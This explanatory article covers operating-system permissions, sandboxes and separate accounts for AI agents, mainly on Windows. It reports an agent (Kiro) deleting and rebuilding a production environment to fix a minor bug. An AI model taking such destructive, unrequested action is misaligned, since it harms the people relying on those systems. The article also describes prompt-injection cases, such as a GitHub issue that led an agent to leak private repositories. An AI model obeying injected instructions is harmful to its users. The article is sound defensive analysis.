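# Operating-system permissions and sandboxes for AI agents

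## How operating systems limit programs, and what changes with agents

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or operating apps, to complete a task. On a personal computer, an agent works through the operating system like any other program, so Windows, macOS or Linux determines which files it can read, which websites it can reach and which other programs it can start. The operating system does this mainly through permissions, which are rules about who may do what, and sandboxes, which are barriers around running code. Both are decades older than AI agents, and on desktop computers they protect a person's files from other people much more than from that person's own software. An agent therefore usually starts with access to nearly everything its user can access. During 2025 and 2026, operating-system makers and agent makers tried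 several ways to limit this access, but by December 2026 they had not settled on a common one.

### From a request to an open file

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. Everything else, from the web browser to the clock, runs as a process, which is a program in execution with its own private memory and no direct access to the disk or the network. A process that needs a file has to make a system call, a request to the kernel in a fixed format. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives open(), read() and fork() as examples; fork() starts a new process. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly every read of stored data on a Unix-like system goes through the one read call. A process also has to open a file before it can read it, so the kernel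 is a good place to check whether access should be allowed.

The guard checks the process's user account against the file's access control list. Every process runs under a user account, normally that of the person who started it, and passes that account on to any process it starts. Microsoft's Windows documentation, *Access Rights*, describes a process as acting on a user's identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines an access control list as a list of the principals that may have access to an object. A principal is the person, account or program in whose name the system authorises an action.

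Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* describes how Windows decides whether a process may use a file. Each process carries an access token, which records the user's account, the groups that account belongs to and the current login. If the file has no access list, Windows lets everyone use it. Otherwise, Windows checks the list's entries in order, skipping those for users or groups that aren't in the token. It refuses the request as soon as an entry denies any of the requested rights, and grants it once the entries checked so far allow all of them. If it reaches the end of the list and any right has not been allowed, it refuses. A denial for one user should therefore be placed above any grant to that user's group, because Windows may otherwise grant the request before it reaches the denial.

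The operating system allows or denies access to a file based on the account the program runs under, the file's access list and the right requested, regardless of what the program is for or why it needs the file this time.

### Ambient authority and least privilege

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of access ambient authority, which it defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where doors open for anyone judged worthy. A Unix program that calls open() presents no credential for that particular file; the call either succeeds or fails. In practice, a program has access merely because of who started it, whether or not anyone intended that access for the task.

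Ambient authority conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had set down a generation earlier. Under this principle, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. A second was that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

Ordinary desktops fall far short of it, and Miller and colleagues trace the problem to access lists. An access list has to name its subjects, so whoever maintains it has to keep track of which subjects exist. That is manageable for people, who join and leave an office a few times a year, but hopeless for processes, which start and stop every second. Systems built on access lists therefore group all of a person's processes under one account, so a tax program and a downloaded game started by the same person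 get the same permissions. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no such system that treated individual processes as separate subjects.

People accepted this because most programs did a predictable job and a person usually chose the files. It was never very safe. Malicious software has always exploited it, since a user who is tricked into running a program gives it all of the account's permissions.

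### What phones do differently

Phones took another route. Android and iOS keep each app's data apart from the data of other apps. As Pirch and colleagues describe the permission side, an app declares in advance what it needs, and the user has to agree before it can get at certain features or data. A newly installed phone game cannot go through the owner's photographs unless the owner lets it. On a traditional desktop it can, and nobody has to agree to anything beyond starting the game. (Desktop systems have since borrowed from phones, macOS especially, so the contrast is now one of degree.)

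The phone design combines a sandbox with permissions. A permission lets a given principal take a given action on a given resource, such as letting Alice read a file. A sandbox limits what running code can reach, regardless of what the code tries or who started it. Suppose Alice runs a file converter in a sandbox that contains a single folder, and her tax return is in another folder. The converter cannot open the tax return, even though Alice's account still has permission to read it. Ordinary permissions still apply inside the sandboxed folder, so the converter can access only what both the sandbox and the permissions allow. The major desktop kernels all include tools for creating such sandboxes.

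Phone permissions do not carry straight over to agents. They attach to an app, which makes sense because a weather app does roughly the same thing every day. An agent might fix a program in the morning and sort invoices after lunch, so permissions tight enough for one job will usually be wrong for the next. Pirch and colleagues want similar limits on agents' add-ons, since a weather add-on has no reason to access private email and a spreadsheet add-on does not need to run arbitrary commands. But even a narrow description of an add-on does not determine what will happen, because the model picks the steps at run time and can pick different ones for the same add-on, depending on its other input.

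### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he describes as a nearly true story.

Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable form) in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

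Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. The licence and the code that wrote the debugging output were both correct.

The obvious fixes did not work. If the compiler refused every file in the system directory, it would block people who had a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing only BILL would require a new rule for every other sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but later found applications that needed more than two. At one point, Hardy's written rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

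Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass on.

### Prompt injection

An agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It has its user's authority, but much of what it reads, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, comes from other people. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such material so that the agent follows them. Microsoft calls it XPIA, short for cross-prompt injection attack. Security companies have also drawn the link to Hardy. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

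The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the outside material as one body of text. Pirch and colleagues compare this with an older problem in computer memory, which holds both instructions and data. Attackers used to slip instructions in as data, until systems began marking areas of memory that the processor must not execute. Nobody has a comparably reliable marker for text. When the group hid extra commands in untrusted material, the attack succeeded against three of four open-source agents within three attempts. The exception was IronClaw, which was designed with security as a main aim.

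A case from May 2025 closely resembles the Tymshare story. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that a malicious issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to fetch data from private repositories and publish it in a proposed code change. The attacker had no access to the private repositories, but the agent had their owner's access. Software Mansion includes the case in a list of agent security incidents.

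The parallel is imperfect because Hardy's user supplied only a file name, while a prompt injection supplies the whole task. Capabilities would have protected the billing file, but they would do less for an agent that legitimately holds one capability to read private code and another to publish changes. The model chooses which capability to use, and the attacker's text is part of the input that guides its choice. Narrower access limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to hijack.

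### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also do damage by mistake, without anyone tampering with them, such as by deleting the wrong folder or misjudging what a command will do. A likely example in Software Mansion's list is Alexey Grigorev's March 2026 report that an agent had wiped production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use) with a command in Terraform, a tool for creating and deleting cloud resources.

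In other cases the agent does what it meant to do, but exceeds its authority to finish the task. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes such a case involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which was working on a small bug in a dashboard for tracking cloud spending. Kiro had the same operator-level access as the engineer using it, and nothing required it to ask before acting. It chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it from scratch, and the dashboard was down for thirteen hours in one of Amazon's mainland China regions. Docker offers a sandbox for agents, so it has an interest in such stories, but the pattern is easy to recognise.

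Hijacking, mistakes and overreach call for different remedies. A filter that catches injected text does not prevent a mistaken deletion. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at finding a route to the goal that nobody thought to forbid. Limiting access caps the damage from all three. But if the account has the right to delete a file, the access check allows the deletion, whether the cause is hijacking, a mistake or overreach.

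### Updating a website with the developer's account

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, gives a useful example for comparing the controls. A developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent has to read and write the website's repository and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs there, but it should not be able to change that configuration.

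Now suppose the developer also maintains the server and so has permission to edit its configuration. The developer starts the agent like any other program.

| Resource | What the task needs | What the developer's account, and so the agent, can do |
|---|---|---|
| Website repository | Read and write | Read and write |
| Build and test tools | Run | Run |
| Production server configuration | Read | Read and write |
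| The developer's mail, saved keys and other projects | Nothing | Read and write |

The agent's process and every tool it starts run under the developer's account. Partway through the task, the agent finds that the new page will not work with one of the server's settings. Changing the setting is the quickest fix, so the agent makes a system call to open the configuration file for writing. The kernel checks the file's access list, which gives the developer's account write permission, and opens the file. The change may break the live site. An investigator who looks up which account made it will find the developer's.

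Keeping the configuration on another server makes little difference. The developer probably has a key for that server saved in a file, and the agent can read the file. The local kernel checks only whether the account may read the key. The server then accepts the key and treats the agent as the developer.

The developer could tell the agent to leave the configuration alone, and that would help on most days. But Pirch and colleagues note that security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only through the model, and that text the model reads later can override it. In all four agents they studied, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. Microsoft's post likewise states that an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

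Editing the access list is no better. Denying the developer's account write access would stop the agent, but it would also stop the developer, who sometimes needs to change the configuration. The list can't give the agent permissions separate from the developer's for this particular job.

One option is to give the agent its own account, so that the access list can grant it different permissions from the developer's. Another is to run it under the developer's account, inside a boundary that allows less than the account does. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as letting agents do useful work without "the full authority of the user's session". For coding agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which the agent itself stays in that session, while its tool calls and the code it runs can go into containers. With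 either approach, someone still has to write the rule that this agent may read the server's configuration but not change it, because no access list on the machine contains that rule.

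## Leaving agents off until someone turns them on

People can decide whether a computer should host agents at all before deciding which files those agents may open. In November 2025, Microsoft added a switch for this, called "Experimental agentic features", to test versions of Windows 11. The switch is off by default. In the first version, a single click both turned agents on and set what they could reach, although these are separate decisions.

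### The Windows switch

In October 2025, Microsoft announced its plan in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps and can change local files. Copilot Actions works on the PC only when the switch is on. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) describes how the agent was then released gradually to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, everywhere except the European Economic Area.

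Only an administrator of the device can turn the switch on, and doing so turns it on for every user, including standard users and other administrators. Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* shows that the setting is a single value in the machine-wide part of the Windows registry (the database of system settings), so no user has a separate one. If Alice turns it on for a family computer, it is also on for Bob, who never sees the confirmation that Windows showed her.

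According to Microsoft's support page for the setting, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning it on lets Windows create accounts for agents and give them a workspace, which is a contained area with its own desktop. It also lets apps such as Copilot get access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft describes the setting as a security feature with "no AI capabilities on its own". That is true of the accounts and the workspace, which limit an agent, but the folder access extends what an agent can do.

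The same page warns that models may hallucinate and produce unexpected output, and that prompt injection through a document or an app's interface may lead an agent to send data out or install malware. In November 2025 Microsoft also advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* focused on that line. Microsoft later softened the wording, and now recommends that people read the information and understand the implications of enabling an agent.

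### Six folders

Microsoft's October plan was inconsistent about which files an agent could reach by default. As a general principle, an agent would start with limited permissions and could access resources, including local files, only if the user had explicitly granted access. During the preview, however, Copilot Actions would have access to a set of personal folders from the start and would need the user's authorisation only for data outside them.

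The November build followed the preview arrangement. According to Microsoft's wording from that time, preserved in Brink's tutorial, turning the setting on let Windows grant an agent read and write access to all six folders if it needed files in the user's profile. Users could withhold the folders only by turning the whole setting off. The news site Windows Latest installed the build and reported the same read and write access, although the workspace did not work yet. Windows Central reported that no AI app supported it yet. Few files can have been at risk in those first days, but under Microsoft's published design, users who agreed to try agents also opened their documents to them.

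The agent still had less access than a program running under the user's own account, because the rest of the profile stayed mostly closed to it. But on a home computer those six folders may hold most of what the owner cares about. Files from strangers also arrive in Downloads, so an agent could read hidden instructions there and act on them in the other folders.

Microsoft changed this on 5 December 2025. In preview builds from 26100.7344 on, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests files in the six folders. Each agent also has its own page in Settings with three options:

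- "Allow always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user at each request.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

Permission for one agent does not carry over to another. Windows also asks the user before it lets an agent run a registered connector, which offers the agent a fixed list of actions in an app or service. It runs these connectors in a contained environment by default. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344 (Dev & Beta Channels)* (2025) describes a File Explorer connector that lets agents find and organise local files with the user's consent.

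This is a real improvement, and it also helps Bob, because Windows should now ask him before an agent opens his folders. The permissions are still coarse, though. As Microsoft describes the three options, each covers all six folders, so a person who wants help sorting holiday photographs has to give the agent access to Documents as well. "Allow always" has no end date, although Microsoft's principles on the same page call for agent privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". An agent also needs no consent for folders that every signed-in account can use, such as public user profiles, or for apps installed for all users.

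### What a person agrees to

People can opt in to quite different things, and Windows had several of them in place at once by the end of 2025.

| Level of consent | Example in Windows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The "Experimental agentic features" switch | Which agents will run, for whom and on what |
| Agent | The Settings page for each agent | What the agent will do with its access |
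| Resource | Consent to the six folders, or to a connector | Which files the job requires, and for how long |
| Task | No direct equivalent; "Ask every time" comes closest | |

For a developer who wants an agent to update a website, turning on the switch is separate from giving the agent access to the site's files. The switch only allows the computer to host agents in workspaces. The developer can then give the agent access to the six folders on the agent's own page. If the repository is in Documents, the agent also gets everything else in Documents. If the repository is elsewhere in the profile, none of the three options covers it, and the developer has to share the folder with the agent's account, as they would with a colleague.

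None of this lets the developer set the narrower rule they want for this job. "Ask every time" gives the developer more chances to refuse, but the prompt is about access to folders, so the developer can't tell from it whether the agent needs a file to update the website or is fetching it because of a hidden instruction. The setting also helps only if people read the prompts.

Users can also give consent for a single app. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the agent in the Edge browser as experimental and opt-in, separately from the Windows switch. On the Mac, Full Disk Access lets an app read nearly all of a user's data. Users grant it to one app at a time, and Apple makes them take extra steps to do so.

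### Recall

Microsoft had already been through an argument about defaults with Recall, a feature that regularly saves snapshots of the screen so that people can search for things they have seen. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to have the feature on by default on a new class of PCs. Security researchers objected that the snapshots would give an intruder a searchable record of almost everything the owner had done. In June 2024, before general release, Microsoft made Recall opt-in.

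According to an older version of *Policy CSP*, Microsoft's reference for the settings that organisations can impose on Windows, Windows saved Recall snapshots unless an administrator had blocked them. In the current version, Recall is not available on an organisation's computers until an administrator makes it available. Each user then has to opt in to saving snapshots, and the administrator cannot do this for them.

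Recall now has a stricter consent rule than agents do. An administrator can forbid Recall but cannot consent to it on another user's behalf, whereas a single administrator can turn on agents for every user of the device. This difference is hard to justify by risk, since Recall records the screen, while an agent can change or delete files. The folder prompts of December 2025 restored some individual consent, but only for the folders and connectors they cover.

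The precedent supports combining an opt-in default with other protections. In 2024, along with the new default, Microsoft announced encryption for the snapshots and required people to prove their presence with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN, before viewing them. Those measures protect people who turn Recall on, since the default no longer protects them.

### What administrators can enforce

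An organisation may not want to leave the choice to whoever has administrator rights on a laptop. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) announced a public preview of policies for agent workspaces and connectors. IT administrators set these policies through tools such as Group Policy and Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices.

The policy reference lists separate controls for workspaces, connectors and remote connectors. An organisation can set each one to let the user decide, which is the default, or to force the feature on or off. It can therefore block workspaces altogether, or allow workspaces and block connectors. It can also turn agents on for employees who would rather not have them, which the Recall rules would not permit for snapshots.

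Another policy sets the minimum security for connectors, and its values include "restricted" and "bypass". By default, a connector must meet Microsoft's requirements for packaging, signing and containment. Microsoft intends "bypass" for developers who need to test connectors that don't meet these requirements, so an organisation would have good reason to disallow it on ordinary staff machines.

These controls apply to the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows but not to Windows Pro, and Microsoft lists them for Insider builds only. A small firm on Windows Pro can keep staff from turning on the switch by withholding administrator rights. But everyone in a small firm is often an administrator, and Windows Pro has no equivalent policy to stop administrators from turning it on.

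### Where the switch stood in 2026

The switch remained a preview for at least the first half of 2026. In January, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agentic experiences* (2026) reported that Microsoft was promoting agent features "built right into Windows" to developers while the setting was still in test builds. In June, Microsoft's support page still listed the setting under the same name and as a preview. It is unclear whether Microsoft had renamed it or released it generally by December 2026. Microsoft warns testers that it may change or drop Insider features.

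Newer features had their own controls. In April 2026, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reported that Windows would let people follow agents' progress from the taskbar, and that this feature was off by default and open to other companies' agents. In October, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* described a Copilot that would act on the PC "with your permission". A tutorial from the same month, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions*, covers a separate switch in the Copilot app that lets Copilot act automatically. This switch can apply to one account or to all users, which suits a shared computer better.

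Not every Windows feature that Microsoft calls agentic is opt-in. *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026) reported in October that the 26H2 update included an AI agent in the Settings app that people could not turn off on the commonly used editions. This is consistent with Microsoft's policy reference, which says the feature is on by default and lists a policy for disabling it on Enterprise and Education but not Pro. Microsoft describes the feature as a search aid that understands ordinary language, and such a tool can do much less damage than an agent like Copilot Actions with write access to Documents. Still, leaving the main switch off does not guarantee that Windows has no active agent.

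### Does the default protect people?

Many people never change a default, so an attack that works against Copilot Actions should reach far fewer of them if the feature is initially turned off. Those who turn it on have at least had the chance to read a warning. The limited release also helps Microsoft, which describes it as a way to gather feedback and strengthen security. For example, the folder change, whatever prompted it, replaced a poor design within three weeks, while only testers had the feature.

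Critics can object that a switch offers a bad choice. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post on its newer containment software, concedes that customers may feel they must either give agents unrestricted access or block them and lose the benefits, and calls both options unacceptable. The first version of the agent switch came close to that choice for personal folders. *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*, an article from It's FOSS, objected to the access the feature required even though it was optional.

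A warning also moves part of the risk onto the person who clicks past it. To make an informed decision about prompt injection, that person has to know roughly how an agent reads a document and why it might obey instructions in it. One commenter on Brink's tutorial wondered what "agent" and "agentic" meant, since Microsoft did not seem to define them. This is only one comment, but most PC owners probably know less than someone who reads tutorials on Windows settings. They may also have little reason to learn, and if an app they want needs the switch turned on, they will turn it on.

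Leaving the switch off does not stop agents from running, though both sides of this argument tend to assume it does. The switch controls agent accounts, workspaces and the access that goes with them. A developer can leave it off and install a coding agent as an ordinary program, which needs none of these. That agent runs with all the access of the developer's account, and Windows shows no warning about prompt injection when it starts. An agent in a workspace has its own account and, since December 2025, has needed consent to access the six folders. A developer who declined Microsoft's feature on security grounds may therefore be running the less restricted agent.

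This badly weakens the claim that the default reduces exposure. The default does reduce exposure to Copilot Actions and anything else built on the workspace, but the number of people who leave the switch off is little guide to how many are safe from agents. It also weakens the argument from informed consent, because the warning appears only on the better-protected route. The case for giving Microsoft time to learn still holds, since it concerns only Microsoft's own feature.

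Pressure to turn on the switch would do some good if it moved agents out of people's own accounts and into separate ones. But turning it on does not move an agent that is already installed, because the agent's maker has to build it to use the workspace. Similarly, Microsoft Execution Containers, which became generally available in October 2026, contain an agent only where a developer or administrator has chosen to use them.

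Leaving agents off by default is a sensible way to release an immature feature, but a weak way to control agents in general. For a default to cover the developer's coding agent, Windows would have to recognise it as an agent when it starts. Windows can't tell from the ordinary file check whether a person or a model is choosing what the program does next.

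## Separate accounts and sessions for agents

If an agent has its own user account, the ordinary file check can give it access to different files from its user. Microsoft's agent workspace in Windows 11 works this way. Microsoft later offered a similar arrangement to other companies' agents through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software layer that runs agents and their tools in several kinds of sandbox. Both also give the agent a separate session, a running login with its own desktop, clipboard and input.

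### From a new account to an open file

In the agent workspace, Microsoft gives the agent a standard account, the kind without administrator rights, and everything the agent does runs under it. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, read the published source code of MXC and found these steps in a full run of its session isolation:

1. The program that wants to run an agent registers with Windows.
2. Windows creates a new account for the agent and chooses its name.
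3. The program asks Windows to share certain folders with that account.
4. Windows starts a session for the account.
5. The agent's code runs in the session, and MXC relays its input and output to the program that started it.
6. Windows ends the session and deletes the account.

The new account starts with no access to the user's files, so the program has to share folders with it. According to Holmwood, Windows also blocks the account from accessing the user's registry settings and secrets that Windows encrypts for that user.

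Suppose the developer from the website example shares the repository with the agent's account. Windows adds an entry to the folder's access list that lets this account read and write, and the files inside inherit the entry. The agent then asks to open the home page for writing. The kernel skips the developer's entry because the agent's access token doesn't include the developer's account. It then reaches the agent's entry and opens the file.

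Later the agent looks for the key to the production server, which the developer keeps in their profile. The file's access list has entries only for the developer, the system and the administrators. The agent's token matches none of them, so the kernel finds no entry that grants access and refuses the request. The model may try another command, but every program it starts runs under the same account and fails the same check.

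Giving the agent its own account also lets the developer set the rule that the access list couldn't express when the agent used the developer's account. If the server configuration file is on the PC, the developer adds an entry that gives the agent's account read-only access to it. The developer can still read and change the file.

This separation depends on which folders people share. Holmwood found a filter in the MXC code that Microsoft's programmers had labelled an "emergency mitigation". It silently drops requests to share a whole drive, the Windows directory, the folder that holds everyone's profiles and a few other system folders. Windows applies a grant to everything beneath the folder, so sharing the C: drive would have opened nearly the whole disk to the agent. The filter only compares the text of the path, and the programmers' comments list ways around it, such as old-style short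 file names and links. The blocked folders Holmwood lists don't include an individual user's profile, so a careless program could apparently still share a whole profile.

### A separate desktop

A program on a shared Windows desktop can usually read the clipboard and can often send keystrokes to other programs' windows. If a developer copies a password while an agent is running on the same desktop, the agent can read it. The agent could also type into an open terminal or display a window that imitates a login page. Microsoft says that separate sessions reduce these risks because the agent has no access to the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices.

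The user and the agent can also work at the same time without competing for control of the mouse. Microsoft considers a session more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, but the agent still shares a kernel with everything else on the PC.

Windows treats the agent much like a second logged-in user. Microsoft acknowledged that in early builds, a PC would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. Anyone who tried to shut down the PC might see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

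This separation makes it harder for the agent to help with some tasks. The agent can't finish a form the user has half filled in or paste something they have just copied. It can run only the apps available to all users of the PC, so a developer who installed build tools for their own account may have to install them again for the agent. The user doesn't normally see the agent's desktop, so Windows has to provide a way to watch the agent and take over.

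MXC also offers process isolation, which Microsoft recommends for coding agents because they have to respond quickly. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* explains that process isolation keeps the agent in the user's session and limits it through policies, so the agent doesn't get its own desktop.

When Microsoft announced MXC's session isolation in June 2026, it planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first. These have no desktop for a person to see or click on, so they suit an agent that runs commands for hours but not one that clicks through apps, as Copilot Actions already did in the agent workspace.

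### Identities beyond one PC

Other computers don't recognise a local account, so for organisations, Microsoft connects agents to Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. Windows can give an MXC session either a local identity or one from Entra. Holmwood found that with an Entra identity, MXC passes a short-lived token to Windows and does not store it.

An agent's entry in Entra, called an Entra Agent ID, has no password or key of its own. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) explains that a template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all the agents created from it. The organisation therefore doesn't have to manage a password for every agent, but anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could probably act as any of those agents.

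An agent with its own identity can still be very powerful. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that Entra does not let an agent hold its most powerful role, Global Administrator, but does let an agent be an Exchange Administrator, who runs the organisation's mail system.

Microsoft also uses these identities in Windows 365 for Agents, which lends agents Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that run in Microsoft's data centres. An agent takes a Cloud PC from a pool, does a task and returns the machine, which the service then resets. Microsoft ties the agent's identity to the session rather than the machine because the next task may run on a different machine.

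### What had shipped by December 2026

Cloud versions of these features generally arrived before the versions for a person's own PC. Before MXC's general release, Microsoft listed session isolation as experimental and available only in Insider builds, and warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. MXC became generally available in October, but it is unclear whether session isolation was still experimental then. In the release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft promised that Windows would "soon" use Entra to help distinguish an agent's activity from a user's.

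At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) announced controls for agents on employees' PCs, including a way to restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, found that almost all the device management announcements were in preview or private preview. Marcussen (2026), in *Windows 365 for Agents*, described another preview from the conference, which lets agents on Cloud PCs use their own identities to reach applications on a company's own servers.

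| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace in Windows 11 | In preview from November 2025, and still in preview in June 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental in mid-2026; unclear after MXC's general release in October |
| Entra distinguishing agent from user on a PC | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available since May 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID for agents built on other companies' platforms | In preview, with the rollout due to finish in December 2026 |
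| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available since June 2026 |

### Telling the agent's actions from the user's

When an agent has its own account, its actions can be logged under that account instead of its user's. If someone changes a server's configuration file overnight, and Windows was set to record changes to that file, an investigator can see which account made the change.

MXC's temporary accounts make this harder. Log entries still refer to an account after Windows has deleted it, so someone has to keep a record of which agent used the account and for what job. An Entra identity can outlast the session.

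A coding agent that runs in the user's session uses the user's account, so the account name in the log does not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. For this case, Microsoft describes tagging the agent's processes and access tokens. The tags make the log clearer but do not by themselves restrict what the agent can do.

One of Microsoft's more ambitious goals is non-repudiation, which in security usually means that whoever did something can't credibly deny it later. For agents, Microsoft defines it as making all their actions observable and distinguishable from the user's. Separate accounts largely make agents' actions distinguishable, but they don't make every action observable, since Windows doesn't log everything an account does.

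Microsoft also says that Windows "should" be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident audit log, in which any later alteration would leave a trace. It does not list the log among the features that the agent switch turns on. Windows Latest went further, presenting such logs as one of the protections that Microsoft says agents have. It is unclear whether the log existed by December 2026.

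Ordinary audit records are more developed. In late 2025, Microsoft was previewing auditing for connectors. For Cloud PCs, Microsoft describes records that let security staff trace a task from the user's request to the agent's actions. But Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that an audit record is tamper-evident only if the system that stores it makes it so.

Silverlock's proposal, published by the network company Cloudflare, also recommends that logs show whether the agent read, changed or deleted something, and on whose behalf. The entries should come from software outside the model, because an attacker who can influence the model's actions can also influence its account of them. Even a good log may not show why the agent acted. If the agent changed a page on the website, its account name doesn't show whether it was following the developer's request or instructions that a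 stranger had hidden in a bug report.

### What a separate account doesn't protect

An agent with its own account can use any folder that is open to every signed-in user, so older sharing choices can expose private files. A family may have put its tax records in a shared folder because only relatives had accounts. Many developers keep their code in a folder at the top of the C: drive, where Windows normally lets any signed-in account change files, so an agent could alter that code even though nobody had shared it with the agent.

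People can prevent the agent from accessing an app by installing it only for particular accounts. In June 2026, Holmwood could not determine exactly what else an MXC agent account could reach, because the account's privileges were set by a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released. Microsoft has said it will add stricter rules for agent accounts in later versions.

A local account also doesn't limit the access a user gives the agent to online services. To publish the new website, the developer might give the agent a GitHub token. GitHub checks only the token, so the agent can do whatever the token allows, which may include changing the developer's other repositories. Similarly, if the developer signs in to a website inside the agent's workspace, the agent can do whatever that login allows. The separate account does help protect logins saved in the developer's own browser, since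 those are in the developer's profile.

Deleting the agent's account doesn't cancel the token either. According to Silverlock, long-lived credentials often outlast the work they were issued for and remain in memory, logs or settings, where someone else can use them.

### A separate Linux user or a spare computer

People were separating programs this way long before Microsoft built agent accounts. Unix administrators commonly run a web server under its own account, so that someone who breaks into the server doesn't get everyone's files. Android gives each app its own Linux user ID for a similar reason. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run continuously on its owner's computer. Some people create a separate Linux user for it too, or install it on a spare machine.

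On Linux, the owner creates a user account for the agent, gives it access to the folders it needs and starts the agent under that account. The kernel then checks the agent's file requests much as Windows does. This works with tools that every Linux system already has, but the owner has to maintain the permissions by hand, and the agent can still read any file that is open to all users. The owner also has to avoid giving the agent unrestricted use of sudo, a command for running programs as the administrator, since that would undo the separation. A new Linux user does not automatically get a separate graphical desktop.

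A spare computer is a stronger barrier. It holds only the files the owner puts there, and the owner can wipe it if the agent damages the system. But a spare computer costs more and may still be able to reach other devices on the home network. Neither arrangement protects the owner's email once the owner has signed the agent in to it, and many people want a personal agent specifically to handle their email. By June 2026, OpenClaw could also use MXC on Windows, a ready-made alternative for users who would otherwise have to set up the separation themselves.

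### Acting as itself or acting for its user

Organisations still have to decide whose permissions an agent should use. In Microsoft's examples, an agent that helps an employee organise their inbox acts for the employee, using access they have delegated to it, while an agent that sorts support tickets on its own acts as itself, with its own access. Microsoft explains that Entra supports both, since an autonomous agent gets tokens in its own name and an agent that a user calls can get tokens for that user.

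An agent with its own account can have far fewer permissions than any employee. It can keep working when the person who set it up is on holiday, and the organisation can shut it off without locking anyone else out. By contrast, Burgerhout describes a control, in preview, that marks a whole device as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent on it. The device then loses access to company data, which cuts off the employee as well as the agent.

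The drawback is that someone has to decide what each agent may reach and keep that decision up to date. By November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing them.

An agent that acts as itself can also become a confused deputy. If the ticket agent is allowed to read customers' payment records, an employee who has no right to see them could ask the agent to look one up, and the database would allow the lookup because the request came from the agent.

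This is much less likely if the agent uses the employee's permissions, because the database would refuse the agent anything it would refuse the employee. Microsoft's *MSAL & Entra Agent IDs* (2025) gives a similar reason for delegation: the agent should act with the person's permissions instead of having blanket access of its own. Nobody has to draw up a new set of permissions for the agent, either. But the employee's permissions are usually much broader than the task requires, so a hijacked agent could do a lot of damage.

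Microsoft Entra restricts an agent working on a user's behalf to the permissions delegated to it. Microsoft says the tokens can also record who is making the request and for whom, so the logs don't have to attribute everything to the user.

Silverlock would go further and issue a new credential for each task, which names the agent, the person it is acting for and the task. The agent could do only what the task, the person's permissions and its own permissions all allowed, and the credential would expire by the end of the task. In the website example, the agent might be able to change the repository for the next hour but not the server configuration, even though the developer can change that too.

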